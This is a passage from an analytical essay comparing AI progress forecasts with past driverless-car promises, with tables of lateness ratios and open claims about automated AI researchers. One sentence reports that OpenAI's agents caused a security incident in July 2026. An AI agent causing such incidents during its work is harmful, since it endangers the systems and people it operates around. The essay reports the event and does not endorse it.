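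| Real research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

This is a rough calculation from two pairs of numbers, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. But 17 minutes is close to Naam's 16, and the two rows would explain how both accounts can be right. The 50% horizon on real work has been growing almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon has hardly grown. Agents became much better at long tasks but still fail short ones almost as often as before, so the measured trend is a fairly good guide to what agents can do for someone who checks the result, but a poor guide to when people can stop checking.

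OpenAI's figures share a weakness with the old test reports, because the company's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers gave agents more monitoring and less coding, the average would rise without any improvement in the agents, just as a company could improve its disengagement rate by moving its test cars to quieter streets. If researchers gave better agents harder tasks of the same length, the average would understate their progress. Monthly success rates for each type of task, with the number of attempts, would show which of these is happening.

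## How recent forecasts about AI agents have done

Several forecasts about AI agents have now reached their target dates, so we can score them the same way as the old forecasts about cars. Most looked ahead a year or less, so a delay of only a few months produces a large lateness ratio. Some of the events came earlier than forecast, which never happened with the carmakers' promises.

### The year of agents

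Jensen Huang called 2025 the year of AI agents, which proved true for programmers but not for most other people. By early September, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Assistants for everyday jobs did much worse. OpenAI launched one in July with an animation of it booking a trip, but such agents struggled to attract users, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. In October, Karpathy still thought agents didn't work.

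In March 2025, Dario Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that programming was not far from a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

The 90% forecast was therefore due to come true between June and September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant Anthropic's, he may not have been far off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company's engineers merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company calls that figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote. Its leaders estimate 90% or more if scripts and experimental code count, but Anthropic doesn't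 say when the share first reached 90%.

If Amodei meant programmers in general, his forecast was too early. Karpathy was writing 80% of his code by hand in November 2025. The software company that He and colleagues studied had pushed its engineers hard to use AI, and AI wrote about 90% of its code changes by April 2026. That was 13 months after Amodei spoke, about twice the six months he had allowed.

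Dario Amodei said only that AI "may" write "essentially all" code, so that forecast can't be wrong. He described the remaining work well. He expected programmers to keep specifying what they wanted and judging whether a design was secure, and Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review AI's work.

Other people with something to promote did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* lists and grades forecasts by named people. It rates Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year. He defined AGI as a program that proves theorems as well as he does, and his forecast was wrong. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematics problems, during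 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36, the same as Christiano's for his 60% forecast on ten cities.

Forecasters with nothing to sell have also pushed back their dates. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, defines "weakly general AI" by a set of tests. In August 2025, its forecast date for such a system was in 2027. By July 2026, the date was August 2028, so it had moved back by about as much time as had passed.

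### The pace of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues described 2025 better than Huang did. They published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, in April of that year. In the scenario's 2025, general assistants are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice and not widely used, while coding agents begin to change programmers' work. During 2027, a fictional company automates all of its coding and then builds superintelligence.

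AI 2027 is a scenario and not quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its co-authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they had accepted a trade-off, since a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. In early 2026 Lifland's median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s, so he wouldn't have been surprised if 2027 passed without it.

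When the group graded the scenario's first year, it compared how far each measurable quantity had moved with how far it moved in the scenario. It averaged the results by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. Progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, or 75% using a simple average of the 15 predictions. If everything takes 1/0.65 times as long as forecast, the lateness ratio is about 1.5, slightly worse than Christiano's 1.4 for ten cities and better than GM's or Baidu's.

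The forecasts overestimated some kinds of progress and underestimated others. The scenario predicted that the best score on the SWE-bench Verified coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The leading company reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of the predicted June. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated the SWE-bench score, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%, and underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

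Customers bought AI faster than people who follow the field expected, even though the models improved more slowly than expected on one test. The opposite happened with self-driving cars, where companies had capable prototypes for years before customers paid for rides. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI, and the share of McKinsey's respondents who credited AI with any profit barely changed.

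The 65% figure is less reliable than it looks. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on the forecasting group's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the group's model, the horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research at the start of 2025, which made progress on that measure look slow whatever happened afterwards. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had since moved further ahead of the forecast and valuations were about on track.

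The group graded its own predictions and published a spreadsheet so that others could check the numbers. Its verdict that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace is weaker evidence, because several were vague. For example, one reader pointed out that the scenario describes models as "frequently" updated but gives no rate.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

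The median forecasts of the AI Futures Project's own members got later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). A later update from the group shortened its timelines slightly more.

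Musk always moved his dates later, whereas these forecasters seem to be responding to evidence. But a median that can move by a year and a half in three months is a very rough guide to when the event will happen.

### Forecasts that were too low

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The panel included AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the answers, according to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert had expected this to take five years and it happened within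 months, so the lateness ratio is close to zero.

However, the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. With a sample that small, a score of 33% is consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 62%. The four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what earlier models could already solve. The panel still underestimated progress, though probably by less than the headline numbers suggest.

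The Forecasting Research Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three older tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI and other risks, and found that domain experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

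Even people who follow AI agents closely have underestimated them. One forecaster's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, describes Claude Opus 4.6's results on METR's longest software tasks. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, but argued that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later.

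The direction of the error depended partly on who made the forecast. People who expected AI soon were too early on the 2025 benchmarks, while a broad panel of experts was too late on LiveCodeBench Pro. Forecasts about self-driving cars split the same way. Industry executives were years too early, and Underwood's panel was ten years too late about the first driverless taxi.

The panel's wrong forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro counts against its long AGI timelines only to the extent that its members expected AGI late because they expected slow progress on tests like this one. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI late if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

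### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced goals of building an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and, in Altman's words, "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). Altman said the company might fail completely. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the intern only as something that would significantly speed up human research, which nearly any useful tool could do.

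OpenAI gave a better definition of the intern before the deadline. In March 2026 it was describing the intern as a system that handles tasks that would take a person a few days, according to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. On 6 September OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements", defining the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

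If OpenAI's claim is right, it met its date, which none of the carmakers did. But its published evidence doesn't cover the hardest part of the definition, because it gives success rates only for tasks of up to eight hours, not several days. A classifier built from an AI agent judged which attempts had succeeded, and more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

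A human intern also needs help, so these figures don't contradict the claim. OpenAI's definition requires a system that can do tasks of a few days "under human direction", but doesn't specify how often it must succeed. By that standard, OpenAI probably did have its intern by September. Someone who had expected a system that could usually finish a three-day job on its own would say that it didn't. This is like the disagreement over whether taxis with remote helpers are driverless, except that here the company that made the promise also chose the definition and measured the results.

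OpenAI's 2028 goal has changed more. In October 2025 the goal was an AI researcher that could run its own projects. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working "in tandem" with people. The Decoder (2026) interpreted this as a retreat from full automation in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In September OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards "an automated AI researcher" by the same date, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions with less human supervision.

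The June version is so loose that it may already be true. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday its research staff worked, which is a significant fraction of the effort. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and an automated researcher as first announced would have to do that too.

The forecasts that have come due can now go on the same scale as those for cars.

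| Forecast | Event taken as the outcome | Time allowed | Time taken | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes about 90% of code changes at one software company | 6 months | Up to 13 months | Up to 2.2 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | An AI company is worth $500 billion | 2 months | 6 months | 3 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Average over all its measured quantities | | | About 1.5 |
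| OpenAI, October 2025 | Research intern, by OpenAI's own measure | 11 months | 10 months | 0.9 |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | 5 years | Months at most | Close to 0 |

These five rows come from four sources and all cover short periods. One is about a company's value and another is about a test score. None is about an agent doing a whole job without supervision, which is the kind of event that driverless cars are supposed to be a warning about.

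### Claims that are still open

The more important forecasts can't be judged yet. Anthropic says that if the trend in time horizons holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in two, three or maybe four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any work a person can do remotely. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident.

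Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Because the company's wording was open to interpretation, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* proposed a precise definition and estimated about a 6% chance of AI meeting it by then.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor with no human involved will exist by the end of 2028. He wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had reached this view reluctantly. He put the chance at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

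*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected much less progress than AI companies' leaders did in the great majority of their forecasts. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

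| Speaker | Event | Date | Probability | Who will judge | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None given | OpenAI | Sells AI and is raising money |
| Anthropic | Tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds | None given | METR, if it can build tasks long enough | Sells AI |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | None given | Nobody named | Sells AI |
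| Amodei | Models that match Nobel Prize winners and can do any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70% to 80% | Nobody named | Runs Anthropic |
| Clark | An AI that could build its successor with no human involved | End of 2028 | Over 60% | Nobody named | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 50% | Nobody named | No product; known for early dates |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | 50% | Nobody named | No product; co-wrote *AI 2027* |
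| Expert panel | AGI | 2050 | 50%, if it comes before 2100 | The panel's members | None as a group; some work in the industry |

The Kokotajlo and Lifland dates are from the spring of 2026 and have since come slightly forward.

Forecasts that included a probability can eventually be given a Brier score. Clark gave 60%, so he will score 0.16 if he is right and 0.36 if he is wrong. But someone will first have to decide whether a system "could plausibly" build its successor, and people could argue about that for years if no company lets one try. The definition of an automated coder has a similar weakness, because it depends on what a company would rather do if it had to choose, and no company is likely to face that choice.

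Anthropic's claim about tasks that take weeks is hard to prove wrong because it applies only if time horizons keep growing as fast as they have. If growth slows, the condition isn't met, so the claim isn't wrong. If growth continues, METR may be unable to confirm it, because it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. OpenAI's forecast in *AI progress and recommendations* is even less specific. The company was "pretty confident" of systems that can make "more significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond", which sets no deadline.

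### Adjusting the March 2028 date

The lateness ratios from driving give a simple way to adjust an announced date:

adjusted date = date of announcement + ratio × (promised date − date of announcement)

OpenAI announced its automated researcher on 28 October 2025 for March 2028, so it allowed itself 29 months.

| Ratio | Source of the ratio | Months from the announcement | Adjusted date |
|---|---|---|---|
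| 1.4 | Christiano's bets on ten cities | 41 | March 2029 |
| 1.54 | The pace of *AI 2027* in 2025 | 45 | July 2029 |
| 2 | GM and Baidu | 58 | August 2030 |

The forecast period has to start in October 2025, because OpenAI has repeated the same date since then. Starting from the September 2026 restatement would give earlier dates, November 2028 and October 2029 for ratios of 1.4 and 2, only because OpenAI had repeated its forecast. However, when OpenAI restated the date, it had just met its intermediate goal, the intern, on time by its own measure. If the researcher's ratio were also about 1, the date wouldn't move.

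These dates depend on three assumptions. The first is that delays grow in proportion to the time allowed. A flat delay of about three years fits Google, Baidu and GM equally well, and it would put the researcher in March 2031, later than any date in the table. The second is that OpenAI's date is a forecast, although Altman called it a goal. The third is that the event is the arrival of a researcher that could run its own projects, not the looser version of June 2026.

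The causes of delay would have to be similar too. Technical problems probably caused most of the wait for the first driverless taxis, but an AI company may also choose to slow down. After its agents caused a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. Neither Christiano's ratio nor GM's includes a long voluntary pause.

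The most important assumption is that the researcher arrives at all, because a promise that never comes true has no lateness ratio to average. At the end of 2022, the average ratio for driverless cars would have been about 2, based on the three promises that had come true, from Brin, Baidu and GM. It would have left out Tesla's 2015 promise, which Tesla didn't keep until it ran its first taxis without staff in January 2026. Including that promise raised the average to about 2.4. Ford's car never launched, so the average will never include its promise.

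In a hypothetical case, ten companies each promise a product within five years. Four deliver after exactly ten years, and the other six give up. All four products took twice as long as promised, so a forecaster doubles the next company's five-year promise and expects its product in ten years. If that company is like the first ten, she has only a 40% chance of being right. Doubling gives her a good estimate of when the product will arrive if it does, but she needs a separate estimate of whether it will arrive at all.

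The August 2030 date applies only if OpenAI's automated researcher eventually exists and is as late as GM's and Baidu's taxis were. If someone gives it a 70% chance of ever existing in the form OpenAI first described, and a 50% chance of arriving by August 2030 if it does, the chance of having it by then is 35%. The 70% has to allow for a change of definition as well as for failure. If OpenAI settles for a system that works in tandem with its staff, the researcher it announced in October 2025 will never have an arrival date, and no later average of delays will include it.
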